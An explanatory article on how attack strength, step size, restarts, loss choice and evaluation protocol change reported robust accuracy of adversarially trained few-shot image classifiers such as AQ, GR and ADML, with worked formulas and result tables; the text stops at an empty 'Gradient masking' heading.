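# How attack strength and evaluation protocol change reported robust accuracy in few-shot image classification

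## What a robust-accuracy figure in few-shot classification measures

Few-shot image classification means recognising new kinds of object from a few labelled pictures of each, commonly one or five. An adversarial attack is a small change to a picture, which a person would barely notice if at all, meant to make a classifier label it wrongly. Researchers have studied the two together since about 2018. They usually measure a classifier's resistance by its robust accuracy, the percentage of test images it still labels correctly after a stated attack. That percentage depends on the classifier, but also on the attack, how much the attacker may change, the number of labelled pictures and how the experimenters draw their test tasks.

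Goldblum, Fowl and Goldstein (2019) reported a typical set of figures in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning*. They trained R2-D2, a few-shot learner from 2018, in the ordinary way and tested it on Mini-ImageNet, a standard collection of small photographs, with five labelled pictures per class. R2-D2 classified 73.01% of the unaltered test images correctly. When they attacked the test images by shifting each pixel value by at most 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, its accuracy fell to 0.00%. The same learner, trained with their method, adversarial querying (AQ), scored 57.87% on unaltered images and 31.52% under the attack. The 31.52% is much less certain than the zero because a stronger attack could lower it.

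### The few-shot task

An ordinary classifier learns a fixed list of classes from many pictures. A few-shot classifier has to handle classes that were absent from its training, so researchers test it on a long series of small tasks, called episodes. An N-way K-shot task has N classes and K labelled pictures of each. *Meta-learning with differentiable closed-form solvers* (Bertinetto, Torr and colleagues, 2018), which introduced R2-D2, gives the example of a 3-way 2-shot task, with three classes and two labelled pictures of each. The letters vary between papers, and *Meta-Learning with Differentiable Convex Optimization* (Lee, Maji and colleagues, 2019) uses "K-way, N-shot" for the same thing.

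To build an episode, the experimenter picks N classes at random from a pool, then K images of each. The classifier adapts using these labelled images, called the support set. The experimenter then tests it on the query set, which contains different images of the same classes. Lee and colleagues test with 15 query images per class, so a 5-way 5-shot episode has 25 support images and 75 queries. The experimenter then discards the episode and draws another. The accuracy in a results table is an average over the queries of many episodes, often two thousand or more.

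Most of these learners consist of a backbone and a head. The backbone is a large network that turns an image into a list of numbers, its features; it stays fixed during testing. The head is a small classifier that the learner fits afresh, for each episode, on the features of the support images. In ProtoNet the head averages the features of each class and assigns a query to the nearest average. R2-D2 uses ridge regression, a linear predictor with a penalty on large weights, which has an exact solution:

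$$W = X^{T}(XX^{T} + \lambda I)^{-1}Y$$

Here X holds the features of the support images, one image per row, Y holds their labels, I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The matrix to invert has one row per support image, 25 in the 5-way 5-shot case, so fitting a new head takes very little computation. MetaOptNet, the learner of Lee and colleagues, instead fits a support vector machine, a linear classifier that maximizes the margin between classes. MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning) does not separate the feature extractor from the head. It learns initial weights for the whole network, then adjusts all of them to each episode in a few steps.

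Ordinary robust accuracy describes a single network, whereas the few-shot figure averages over thousands of slightly different classifiers, one per episode, that share a backbone or a starting point. Most of their robustness seems to come from that shared part. When Goldblum and colleagues adapted an ordinarily trained MAML model to each 5-shot Mini-ImageNet episode using attacked support images, its robust accuracy rose only from 0.03% to 1.55%. MetaOptNet's wide-margin head did not help either, as the model scored 0.00% with ordinary training.

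Three datasets supply most of the published figures. Mini-ImageNet has 100 classes of 600 images each, at 84×84 pixels, commonly split into 64 classes for training, 16 for validation and 20 for testing. CIFAR-FS and FC100 both rearrange CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes at 32×32 pixels. CIFAR-FS has the same 64/16/20 split. *Bilevel Optimization* (2020), a paper on meta-learning algorithms, describes FC100's split as 60/20/20. The FC100 split follows groups of related classes, so close relatives of a test class are less likely to appear in training.

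In all three, the training and test classes are disjoint, so a robust-accuracy figure measures whether resistance learned on some classes carries over to others. A figure for an ordinary classifier does not have to show this. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Defensive Few-shot Learning*, treat this as their central difficulty because standard defences assume that training and test images come from the same distribution, and here they do not. Image size also affects the attack. A colour image has 3,072 pixel values at 32×32 and 21,168 at 84×84, so with the same limit per value, an attacker can change about seven times as many values in the larger image.

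### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Let x be an image, y its true class and δ a change to its pixel values. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) defines the altered image x + δ as an adversarial example if the classifier is right about x but wrong about x + δ, and the size of δ is at most ε, the perturbation budget. Few-shot studies mostly measure the size of δ by the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value, and write ε as a fraction of 255. With ε = 8/255, the attacker may change every pixel value in the image at once by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale, so a value of 100 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108.

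Real attackers don't have to keep to such a rule. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call this kind of limit "highly limited" as a model of real threats. They defend it because it is precise enough to support careful work, and because a classifier that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. A classifier that does well under it may still fail under those conditions, so a high robust accuracy at 8/255 does not guarantee safety in use.

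Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered query images that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy asks for more, since the classifier must be right about the image and about everything within the budget around it. Write $f_S$ for the classifier after it has adapted to the support set S, and Q for the query set. Then

$$\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon)=\mathbb{E}_{(S,Q)}\left[\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{(x,y)\in Q}\ \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f_S(x+\delta)=y\}\right]$$

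The bold 1 equals one when the classifier is right and zero when it is wrong. The minimum is taken over all changes within the budget, so an image counts as correct only if no allowed change fools the classifier. The sum averages over the queries of an episode, and the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over episodes. True robust accuracy can never rise as ε grows, because a larger budget contains every change that a smaller one allows. It therefore can never exceed clean accuracy, which is its value when ε is zero.

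Robust accuracy also needs to be compared with a baseline. In a 5-way task with equal numbers of queries per class, a classifier that gives the same answer for every image is right 20% of the time. No attack can change its answer, so it is perfectly robust even though it has learned nothing about the images. Some published figures are close to this baseline. *Improving Adversarially Robust Few-shot Image Classification with Generalizable Representations* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested AQ on 5-way 1-shot Mini-ImageNet tasks with a 12-layer backbone (ResNet-12). AQ scored 41.89% on clean images and 20.53% under attack at 8/255, about the same as a constant answer would score on the attacked images.

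### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

The minimum in the definition is hard to compute because it covers every altered image within the budget. For a 32×32 colour image stored in whole steps from 0 to 255, a budget of 8/255 allows each of the 3,072 pixel values to take up to 17 levels. That gives as many as 17^3072 altered images, a number with nearly 3,800 digits. Carlini and colleagues remark that worst-case robustness is often computable in theory, for instance by checking every case, but usually intractable in practice.

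Experimenters therefore replace the minimum with a search. They run an attack that proposes an altered image within the budget for each query, and count the queries that the classifier still gets right. A successful attack proves that the image is not robust, but a failed attack may have missed a change that would have worked. Such misses can only raise the count, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one for the same test images. As Doldo and colleagues put it, a stronger attack gives a lower figure and a tighter bound.

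An attack may miss the worst changes to an image, so the robust accuracy it produces is an upper bound. The 0.00% for ordinarily trained R2-D2 can't be an overestimate, because accuracy can't fall below zero. For AQ, the true share on the images tested is 31.52% or less. When Goldblum and colleagues repeated their attack from 20 random starting points, the figure fell to 30.31%. They also report a standard error of at most 0.13 percentage points, based on 150,000 test images. That error reflects chance in which images were drawn and doesn't account for changes the attack missed.

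Comparisons between methods are less reliable than single figures. Suppose one method scores 45% under some attack and another scores 50%. Both figures are upper bounds on true robust accuracy, so if the attack works badly against the second method, the first may be more robust.

Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and there is some evidence that the gap can be small. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) attacked individual images from 100,000 random starting points each. The attacks on an image ended at many different altered versions, but the classifier's loss, a measure of how wrong it was, was nearly the same for all of them, without outliers. They conjectured that no attacker using gradients alone would do much better, but granted that some isolated, far worse image might exist. However,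 they tested ordinary classifiers on only two simple datasets, and their argument depends on the gradients being informative. Under gradient masking, where a model's gradients mislead the attack, all 100,000 attempts could fail, and their agreement would not be evidence of robustness. As Carlini and colleagues stress, such a model makes the attack fail without having fewer adversarial examples. One common precaution is AutoAttack, a fixed set of several attacks in which an image counts as robust only if it survives all of them.

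A lower bound on robust accuracy would be more informative than a tighter upper bound. Certification methods prove, for a given image, that no change within the budget can alter the classifier's answer. The share of images that are both certified and correctly classified is therefore a lower bound on accuracy under any attack within the budget. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) points out that accuracy under a fixed set of attacks, by contrast, guarantees nothing about any other attack. The main results tables for AQ and its successors contain only upper bounds.

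### Projected gradient descent

The attack behind the 31.52%, and behind most few-shot figures, is projected gradient descent (PGD). It improves δ in rounds:

$$\delta^{(i+1)}=\mathcal{P}_{\varepsilon}\Big(\delta^{(i)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x} L(f_S(x+\delta^{(i)}),\,y)\big)\Big)$$

L is the loss, usually cross-entropy, which is large when the classifier gives the true class y a low probability. The gradient ∇L shows, for every pixel value, whether a slight increase or decrease would raise the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so nearly every pixel value moves by the same amount α, the step size. The projection $\mathcal{P}_{\varepsilon}$ then takes any pixel value that differs from the original by more than ε and sets it back to the limit. Implementations also keep the result within the legal range of pixel values. The attack's name includes "descent", although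 it raises the loss, because Mądry and colleagues describe it as descent on the negative loss.

In the usual few-shot test, the support images stay clean, so the head is fixed and only the query image changes from round to round. PGD-n means PGD with n rounds. Goldblum and colleagues ran PGD-20 with ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, starting from a random point within the budget. At that step size, a pixel value can cross its whole permitted range in eight rounds, which leaves at least twelve to search for more damaging combinations of pixel changes. A restart is another run from a new random point, and the experimenter keeps the most damaging result. A single step of size ε from the original image is the older fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The number of rounds, the step size and the restarts can all change the reported robust accuracy, so the name "PGD" alone does not identify an attack.

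### Training against attacks

The standard defence, adversarial training, uses the same search during learning. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem, and AQ carries their formula over to episodes:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{S,(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(f_{\theta,S}(x+\delta),\,y)\right]$$

Here θ denotes the weights shared by all episodes, and $f_{\theta,S}$ is the classifier obtained by adapting them to the support set S. The inner maximization finds the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most, and the outer minimization chooses θ to keep that worst-case loss low. Here too, the inner problem can't be solved exactly, so training approximates it with a few steps of PGD, and the model learns to resist the perturbations those steps find.

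For each batch of episodes, AQ adapts the model to each clean support set, attacks the query images, and then updates θ to reduce the loss on the attacked queries, taking into account how a change in θ would have changed the adaptation. With an attack of n rounds, this takes n + 1 times as many gradient steps as ordinary episodic training. Goldblum and colleagues also trained the R2-D2 backbone adversarially without episodes, on all the training classes at once, and fitted the usual head on top. This version reached 39.13% clean and 25.33% robust accuracy, both well below AQ's.

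AQ is one of a small group of methods, published between 2018 and 2024, whose papers often report one another's results. The earliest is ADML (Yin, Tang and colleagues, 2018, *Adversarial Meta-Learning*), a variant of MAML that adapts the model to attacked images and scores it on clean ones, and also does the reverse, using one-step FGSM attacks. R-MAML (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021, *On Fast Adversarial Robustness Adaptation in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*) also builds on MAML, but it uses attacked images only when updating the shared starting point, not when adapting to each episode. Its training objective includes a term for clean images, and AQ is the special case in which that term has zero weight.

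Li and colleagues posted DFSL in 2019 and published it in a journal in 2023. Like AQ, it trains on attacked episodes, but it adds a penalty when the features or predictions for an attacked image differ from those for the clean original.

GR, the 2022 method of Dong and colleagues, does not use episodes in training. It trains one backbone adversarially on all the training classes, with extra components that learn to detect attacked images and clean up their features, and at test time it classifies each image by the nearest class average. *Adversarially Robust Few-shot Learning via Parameter Co-distillation* (Dong, Koniusz and colleagues, 2024) presents RESISTANCE, which combines training on episodes with training on all the classes. It trains one network on episodes and a second to classify all the training classes, and repeatedly blends their weights into a third network, which is used for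 testing. Other studies start from a large image-text model such as CLIP and adapt it by prompt learning, which trains a few input vectors while the main weights stay fixed.

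## The number of attack steps, their size and restarts

The name PGD-20 gives only the attack's number of steps. To repeat the attack, another researcher also needs the step size, the starting point, the number of restarts and the rule for choosing which altered image to keep. In the few-shot results for AQ, GR and an adversarially trained baseline, changing these settings shifts robust accuracy by amounts ranging from under one percentage point to more than five. For one defence of ordinary classifiers, testing with more steps reduced robust accuracy from 48% to zero.

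### From one step to a hundred

Take again a pixel value of 100, which a budget of 8/255 keeps between 92 and 108. FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original image. If a higher value would raise the loss, FGSM sets this one to 108, and it moves every other value in the image to one of its two limits in the same way. No allowed change is worse than this one if the loss is linear within the budget. Writing g for the gradient, the loss is then

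$$L(x+\delta)=L(x)+\sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

and the sum is largest when every δ_i has size ε and the same sign as g_i. The loss of a real network curves, so the gradient at the original image can be a poor guide to the edge of the budget.

PGD with α = 2/255 takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Starting from the original image, the pixel value moves from 100 to 102, 104, 106 and 108, reaching the edge of the budget in four steps. If no gradient has changed sign by then, the image is exactly the one FGSM produces. Later steps then change only the pixel values whose gradients change sign as others move, because the projection returns the rest to their limits. Moving a pixel value from 108 to 92 takes eight steps. From a random starting point, a pixel value takes between one and eight steps to reach a given edge, and 4.5 on average.

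The table shows how far each attack can move a pixel value in total, and how many times it could cross the full 16-level range.

| Attack at ε = 8/255 | Step size | Total movement | In multiples of ε | Full crossings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 8/255 | 8/255 | 1 | 0 |
| PGD-7 | 2/255 | 14/255 | 1.75 | 0 |
| PGD-10 | 2/255 | 20/255 | 2.5 | 1 |
| PGD-20 | 2/255 | 40/255 | 5 | 2 |
| PGD-100 | 2/255 | 200/255 | 25 | 12 |

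Researchers use PGD-7 mostly in training, where each step adds computation to every update. Dong and colleagues train GR with seven steps and test it with twenty. Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2022) do the same with their own method in *A Simple Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Few-shot Image Classification*. Some studies of CLIP-based classifiers use PGD-100.

### FGSM and PGD-20 on AQ and GR

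Dong and colleagues tested AQ and GR with FGSM and PGD-20 (step size 2/255) at a budget of 8/255. They averaged results over 2,000 episodes and used three backbones, namely ResNet-12 and two four-layer convolutional networks with 64 and 512 channels. All figures below are robust accuracies in per cent, and gaps are in percentage points.

| Dataset, shots | Backbone | AQ: FGSM | AQ: PGD-20 | Gap | GR: FGSM | GR: PGD-20 | Gap |
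|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet, 1 | Conv4-64 | 20.53 | 18.52 | 2.01 | 29.63 | 28.37 | 1.26 |
| Mini-ImageNet, 1 | Conv4-512 | 20.72 | 18.87 | 1.85 | 29.23 | 27.57 | 1.66 |
| Mini-ImageNet, 1 | ResNet-12 | 21.91 | 20.53 | 1.38 | 36.03 | 35.18 | 0.85 |
| Mini-ImageNet, 5 | Conv4-64 | 30.20 | 28.16 | 2.04 | 39.16 | 37.95 | 1.21 |
| Mini-ImageNet, 5 | Conv4-512 | 29.43 | 27.42 | 2.01 | 38.34 | 37.68 | 0.66 |
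| Mini-ImageNet, 5 | ResNet-12 | 32.16 | 30.80 | 1.36 | 53.33 | 50.71 | 2.62 |
| CIFAR-FS, 1 | Conv4-64 | 27.31 | 26.33 | 0.98 | 39.19 | 37.45 | 1.74 |
| CIFAR-FS, 1 | Conv4-512 | 27.94 | 26.95 | 0.99 | 39.60 | 38.03 | 1.57 |
| CIFAR-FS, 1 | ResNet-12 | 30.37 | 29.55 | 0.82 | 40.64 | 39.29 | 1.35 |
| CIFAR-FS, 5 | Conv4-64 | 40.29 | 39.58 | 0.71 | 49.14 | 47.95 | 1.19 |
| CIFAR-FS, 5 | Conv4-512 | 40.27 | 39.34 | 0.93 | 50.34 | 48.69 | 1.65 |
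| CIFAR-FS, 5 | ResNet-12 | 44.91 | 44.01 | 0.90 | 55.53 | 52.66 | 2.87 |

PGD-20 gives the lower figure in all 24 comparisons, by 0.71 to 2.04 points for AQ and by 0.66 to 2.87 points for GR. The smallest gaps are barely larger than the sampling error of two separate sets of episodes. GR scores higher than AQ in every row under both attacks, so the choice of attack doesn't change their order here.

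Gaps this small suggest that the loss of these models is close to linear within the budget, so a single step does most of the damage. Both methods train against PGD, which would encourage this near-linearity. FGSM can fail badly on models trained in other ways, as the case of ADML below suggests, so these results don't show that it is good enough for few-shot tests in general.

One-step attacks are still used. *ANROT-HELANet* (Lee, Dam and colleagues, 2025) generates its adversarial samples with FGSM and reports accuracies of 88.1% at ε = 0.05 and 68.6% at ε = 0.25. Its formula adds the step to feature maps inside the network, not to pixel values, so these ε values have no direct equivalent in 255ths and the accuracies can't be compared with those in the table.

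### Why the step size matters

An attack can move a pixel value by at most the number of steps times the step size. If that product is smaller than ε, an attack that starts from the original image cannot reach the edge of the budget. For instance, twenty steps of 0.1/255 can move a pixel value by at most 2/255. A paper could accurately report that test as PGD-20 at ε = 8/255, even though the attack searched only the inner quarter of each pixel value's allowed range.

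An attack with more steps may move a pixel value less in total if its steps are smaller. Besides PGD-20, Dong and colleagues ran a 30-step attack with a different loss and a step size of 0.8/255. Its steps can move a pixel value by at most 24/255 in total, compared with 40/255 for their PGD-20.

*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports that a poor step size made PGD weaker than FGSM, though its classifiers work on tables of cybersecurity data, not images. In an earlier conference paper, the same researchers had found that ten-step PGD did less damage than FGSM, and reviewers asked how a refinement of FGSM could be worse. The researchers then kept the ten steps and tried five step sizes from 0.005 to 0.10. PGD grew stronger with every increase and was stronger than FGSM at 0.05 and above.

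Their explanation is less convincing than the experiment because it relies on ten steps of 0.01 using up a budget of 0.30, when they add up to only 0.10. FGSM uses the whole 0.30 in one step, which alone could explain much of its advantage at the larger budgets.

Steps can also be too large. With α = 16/255, each step would leave every pixel value at one of its two limits. Even a moderate step size restricts the search. Starting from the original image with α = 2/255, a pixel value can take only nine positions within the budget. Suppose the loss is highest when the value is 107. PGD moves the value up to 106 and then alternates between 108 and 106, because the gradient points down at 108 and up at 106.

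Doldo and colleagues used α = ε/4 on all their models, the same ratio as a step size of 2/255 with ε = 8/255. They chose it because it worked relatively well, though they note that it is not the best step size for every model. Papers also write step sizes in different units, which makes mistakes easy. *MemLoss* (2025), a study of adversarial training for ordinary classifiers, gives α = 0.01 for pixel values between 0 and 1. On a scale of 0 to 255, that is 2.55, slightly more than the "α = 2" that Dong and colleagues give on that scale.

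### Starting points, restarts and stopping rules

A random start helps when the gradient at the original image is very small or misleading, because the attack then follows gradients from a different point. On a fixed classifier, the starting point determines the rest of PGD's path, so two runs with different random starts can fool different images.

**Restarts** make use of this, because an image then counts as robust only if it survives every run. If a single run fools the classifier on some image with probability p, then r runs do so at least once with probability

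$$1-(1-p)^r$$

If a single run succeeds on an image with probability p = 5%, at least one of twenty independent runs succeeds with probability 64%. Restarts make no difference for images on which every run succeeds or every run fails. The fall in robust accuracy therefore depends on how many images have some runs that succeed and others that fail.

The experimenter has to take the worst result across runs for each image. Suppose there are four images, and one run fools the classifier only on image A while another fools it only on image B. Each run alone gives a robust accuracy of 75%, and so does their average. Taking the worst result for each image gives the correct figure, 50%.

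**Keeping the best iterate** means checking the altered image after every step instead of only the last one. PGD can step past a successful change, so an image that fools the classifier at step 12 may no longer do so at step 20. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found that the PGD code in the four most-used Python attack libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returned the last image even when an earlier one had succeeded. They re-ran the published test of one defence, the k-Winners-Take-All network, on 100 images. In 23% of cases, the attack found a successful change and then discarded it. Robust accuracy fell from 67% to 9% after the researchers fixed this fault, increased the number of steps and averaged the gradients over random noise.

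The candidates should also include the original image. It lies within the budget, so a query that the classifier gets wrong before any attack is not robust, even if the attack changes the prediction to the right class.

**Stopping at the first error** gives the same robust accuracy as keeping the best iterate, because both count an image as misclassified if any step fools the classifier. Goldblum and colleagues use this rule with a random start. Stopping early also saves a great deal of computation. For 150,000 query images, PGD-20 needs up to 3 million gradient computations, or up to 60 million with twenty restarts. Across the twelve robust models that Doldo and colleagues attacked, the median fooled image took only two or three steps.

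The attack stops as soon as the classifier is slightly wrong. This doesn't matter for counting errors, but the resulting images may be too weak for other purposes, such as attacking a second model.

### Twenty restarts against two defences

On 5-shot Mini-ImageNet, Goldblum and colleagues measured how much restarts lowered the robust accuracy of two of their R2-D2 models: the AQ model and the one trained adversarially without episodes, which they call robust transfer learning.

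| Attack at ε = 8/255 | AQ | Robust transfer | AQ's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-20, one random start | 31.52% | 25.33% | 6.19 points |
| PGD-20, 20 random restarts | 30.31% | 19.75% | 10.56 points |

Under the same extra attack effort, AQ lost 1.21 points, about 4% of its measured robust accuracy, while robust transfer lost 5.58 points, about 22%. The one-start figures therefore overstated robust transfer's robust accuracy much more than AQ's.

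The robust transfer model must have had more images on which some starting points lead to an error and others don't. In this case the restarts strengthened the paper's conclusion that AQ is the better method, but they could as easily have weakened it, and the one-start figures don't show which way the correction will go.

The researchers also tried MI-FGSM, which takes repeated signed steps like PGD but carries some of the earlier gradients into each new step. It was slightly weaker than PGD-20 with one start on AQ, leaving accuracy at 31.87%, but stronger on robust transfer, where it left accuracy at 24.01%, 1.32 points below the PGD-20 figure.

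### The re-test of ADML

Yin and colleagues tested ADML in 2018 with FGSM alone. They report perturbation sizes of ε = 2 and ε = 0.2 but do not state the pixel scale. On the 0–255 scale, 2 would be a quarter of the budget that later papers use. On 5-shot Mini-ImageNet tasks with clean support images, ADML scored 59.38% on clean queries and 57.03% on queries attacked at ε = 2. The 1-shot figures were 48.00% and 43.00%.

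Other figures in the same paper suggest that this attack was weak. An ordinarily trained MAML model, with no defence, still scored 36.65% under it in the 5-shot test. In tests by Goldblum and colleagues, such a model scored 0.03% under PGD-20 at 8/255. ADML sometimes scored higher under the larger perturbation, as on 5-shot tasks from CIFAR-100, where it scored 65.68% at ε = 2 and 59.15% at ε = 0.2. True robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, but accuracy under FGSM can, because FGSM always takes the full step and may overshoot. ADML had also trained on FGSM images at ε = 2, so it may have learned to resist that particular step.

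Goldblum and colleagues, who called the original attacker weak, implemented ADML again and attacked it with PGD-20 at 8/255.

| Mini-ImageNet test of ADML | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original, FGSM at ε = 2, 5-shot | 59.38% | 57.03% |
| Re-test, PGD-20 at 8/255, 5-shot | 47.75% | 18.49% |
| Original, FGSM at ε = 2, 1-shot | 48.00% | 43.00% |
| Re-test, PGD-20 at 8/255, 1-shot | 26.68% | 16.63% |

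Both robust accuracies in the re-test are below the 20% that a constant answer would score. The nineteen additional steps may not explain the whole fall from 57.03% to 18.49%, because the budget and the model also changed. The budget was probably larger, and the difference in models shows in the clean accuracy, which was 11.63 points lower in the 5-shot test and 21.32 points lower in the 1-shot test.

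Lower clean accuracy can't fully explain the drop in robust accuracy, because ADML kept 96% of its 5-shot clean accuracy under the original attack and only 39% under the new one. It is unclear how much of this difference is due to the number of steps and how much to the perturbation budget. Separating the two effects would require testing one ADML model with both FGSM and PGD-20 at 8/255.

### Where accuracy levels off

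For many adversarially trained models, adding attack steps soon makes little difference to robust accuracy. *MemLoss* reports a CIFAR-10 model whose robust accuracy at 8/255 was 52.23% after 40 steps, 52.13% after 200 and 52.10% after 500. More restarts also lowered it only slightly.

Doldo and colleagues found much the same in 2025 with models from RobustBench, a public collection of robust classifiers. On seven CIFAR models, going from 500 steps to 1,000 lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.09 points. Restarting the attack from a random point whenever it got stuck, within a total of 500 steps per image, lowered it by at most 0.34 points.

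They also explain that the curve flattens because PGD with a fixed step size often returns to an altered image it has already visited, as with the pixel value that alternated between 106 and 108. The gradient there is the same as before, so the attack repeats the same moves and further steps don't help. On eight of the twelve models, stopping at the first repeated image cut the number of steps by about 90% or more without changing the reported accuracy. Among the images on which the attack failed, the median for those eight models reached a cycle after 33 to 88 steps, so the remaining steps of PGD-100 test few new altered images.

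In a smaller study, *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) attacked small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST (28×28 greyscale pictures of clothing), again with α = ε/4. The loss stopped rising sooner, before step 20. The average loss curves looked alike even for adversarially trained models with very different robust accuracies. The step at which images were first misclassified distinguished these models more clearly. A flat loss curve therefore indicates that the attack has finished, but it doesn't measure how robust the model is.

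Direct evidence from few-shot tests is older and less precise. In 2022 Subramanya and Pirsiavash attacked their few-shot classifier with increasing numbers of steps.

| PGD steps | 1-shot robust accuracy | 5-shot robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25.32% | 38.83% |
| 40 | 25.19% | 38.46% |
| 100 | 25.64% | 38.22% |
| 200 | 25.09% | 38.62% |

They conclude that the defence is not sensitive to the number of steps. However, the 95% margins are between 0.52 and 0.57 points, and accuracy sometimes rises and sometimes falls as steps are added. Extending the same attack on the same images and keeping every success could not have raised the accuracy, so the rises must have another cause, such as new episodes, new random starts or successful attacks that were not kept. Given the results in the table, a fall of several points between 20 and 200 steps is very unlikely, but a fall of half a point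 could go undetected.

The early plateau has clear exceptions. On two of the CIFAR-100 models that Doldo and colleagues tested, the attack rarely fell into a cycle within 1,000 steps, and they report that it needs thousands of steps to succeed on some images. Late successes were few on those two models, so accuracy hardly changed.

For other defences, robust accuracy levels off only after far more steps than the original test used. Pintor and colleagues re-tested a group of networks trained to give diverse predictions, whose designers had used only ten attack steps. The group's robust accuracy on 100 images fell from 48% to 0% when the attack ran for 100 steps.

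Pintor and colleagues propose a check that would have exposed this. It records the best loss the attack has found up to each step and measures what share of the total improvement came in the last ten steps. If the share is 1% or more, the attack was still improving when it stopped. Every image failed this check in the ten-step test of the diverse networks.

An attack that passes the check may still overestimate robust accuracy. Under gradient masking, robust accuracy can level off far above its true value because every additional step follows the same misleading gradients. Fixed-step PGD can also stall too early without any sign of masking. After 1,000 steps, the robust accuracies that Doldo and colleagues obtained for CIFAR-100 models still differed by up to about 7 points from those of RobustBench, which uses several different attacks.

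## The attack's loss function and the use of several attacks

PGD changes an image to increase the model's loss, but robust accuracy falls only if the model misclassifies the image. A higher loss usually brings this closer, but when it doesn't, further steps are wasted. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attacked a CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon et al. (2019). An improved PGD with 100 steps on the usual cross-entropy loss lowered the defence's accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%, while the same algorithm with a different loss and five restarts lowered it to 44.50%.

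### Three losses

A classifier gives each class a score, its logit, and picks the class with the highest. Write $z_1,\dots,z_K$ for the logits of the K classes. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, $p_i=e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the true class y:

$$\mathrm{CE}=-\log p_y=-z_y+\log\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j}$$

The CW loss, named after Carlini and Wagner, measures how far the strongest wrong class is ahead of the true one:

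$$\mathrm{CW}=\max_{i\neq y}z_i-z_y$$

CW is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong, whereas no single cross-entropy value separates correct from incorrect predictions. Suppose that in a 5-way task the classifier gives the true class 30% and each of the four wrong classes 17.5%. The prediction is correct, and the cross-entropy is 1.20. If the classifier instead gives the true class 48% and one wrong class 49%, the prediction is incorrect, but the cross-entropy is only 0.73. An attack that maximizes cross-entropy would therefore select the first image over the second, even though only the second is misclassified. With five classes, an error is certain only when cross-entropy exceeds log 5, about 1.61, because the true class then has less than a fifth of the probability.

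Croce and Hein added the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides CW by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$:

$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{\mathrm{CW}}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

For a correctly classified image, DLR lies between −1 and 0. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number does not change DLR, because the numerator and denominator scale by the same factor.

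### Vanishing gradients in a confident classifier

For cross-entropy, the gradient that PGD follows is

$$\nabla_x\mathrm{CE}=\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i-(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y$$

The probabilities of the wrong classes add up to 1 − p_y, so every coefficient shrinks as p_y approaches 1. In exact arithmetic this wouldn't weaken PGD, because it uses only the sign of the gradient. But computers round numbers, and 32-bit floating-point numbers have about seven significant digits and can't represent a positive value much below 10⁻⁴⁵.

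A classifier might give a query logits of 4, 2, 0, 0 and 0, where the first is for the true class. Multiplying all of the classifier's logits by 10 or 100 changes none of its decisions, so its true robust accuracy stays the same.

| Logits | 1 − p_y | CE | CW | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.16 | 0.17 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 40, 20, 0, 0, 0 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | −20 | −0.5 |
| 400, 200, 0, 0, 0 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁷ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁷ | −200 | −0.5 |

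When the true class has a logit of 40 and the runner-up has 20, the computer rounds the true class's probability, p_y, to exactly 1. The true class's term then disappears from the cross-entropy gradient, so the attack raises the runner-up's logit without trying to lower the true one. With logits of 400 and 200, every coefficient in the gradient becomes zero, and no pixel value changes however many steps the attack runs. The gradient of the CW loss is the runner-up's logit gradient minus the true class's, so it does not vanish in either case.

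Croce and Hein showed how the scale of the logits affects an attack on the Atzmon model. They divided the logits by 10, 100 and 1,000 and ran 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy loss each time. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack had little effect. Dividing the logits was enough to give a much more accurate estimate of robust accuracy.

The same could happen in a few-shot learner such as ProtoNet, whose logits are negative squared distances to the class averages. Doubling every feature value would quadruple the logits without changing any decision. An experimenter can check for this by dividing the logits by a constant and repeating the attack. A clear fall in accuracy means the original figure was too high.

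The choice of loss also matters for models without such extreme logits. Croce and Hein compared attacks on 43 models trained to resist ℓ∞ perturbations. Under their best fixed-step version of PGD, average robust accuracy was 54.84% with the cross-entropy loss and 50.42% with the CW loss. Adaptive steps with cross-entropy gave 54.00%. Changing the loss lowered the average by 4.42 points, while changing the steps lowered it by only 0.84. CW and DLR gave similar averages, but on individual models CW was up to 21 points weaker than DLR and never more than 5 points stronger.

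### Gradient masking

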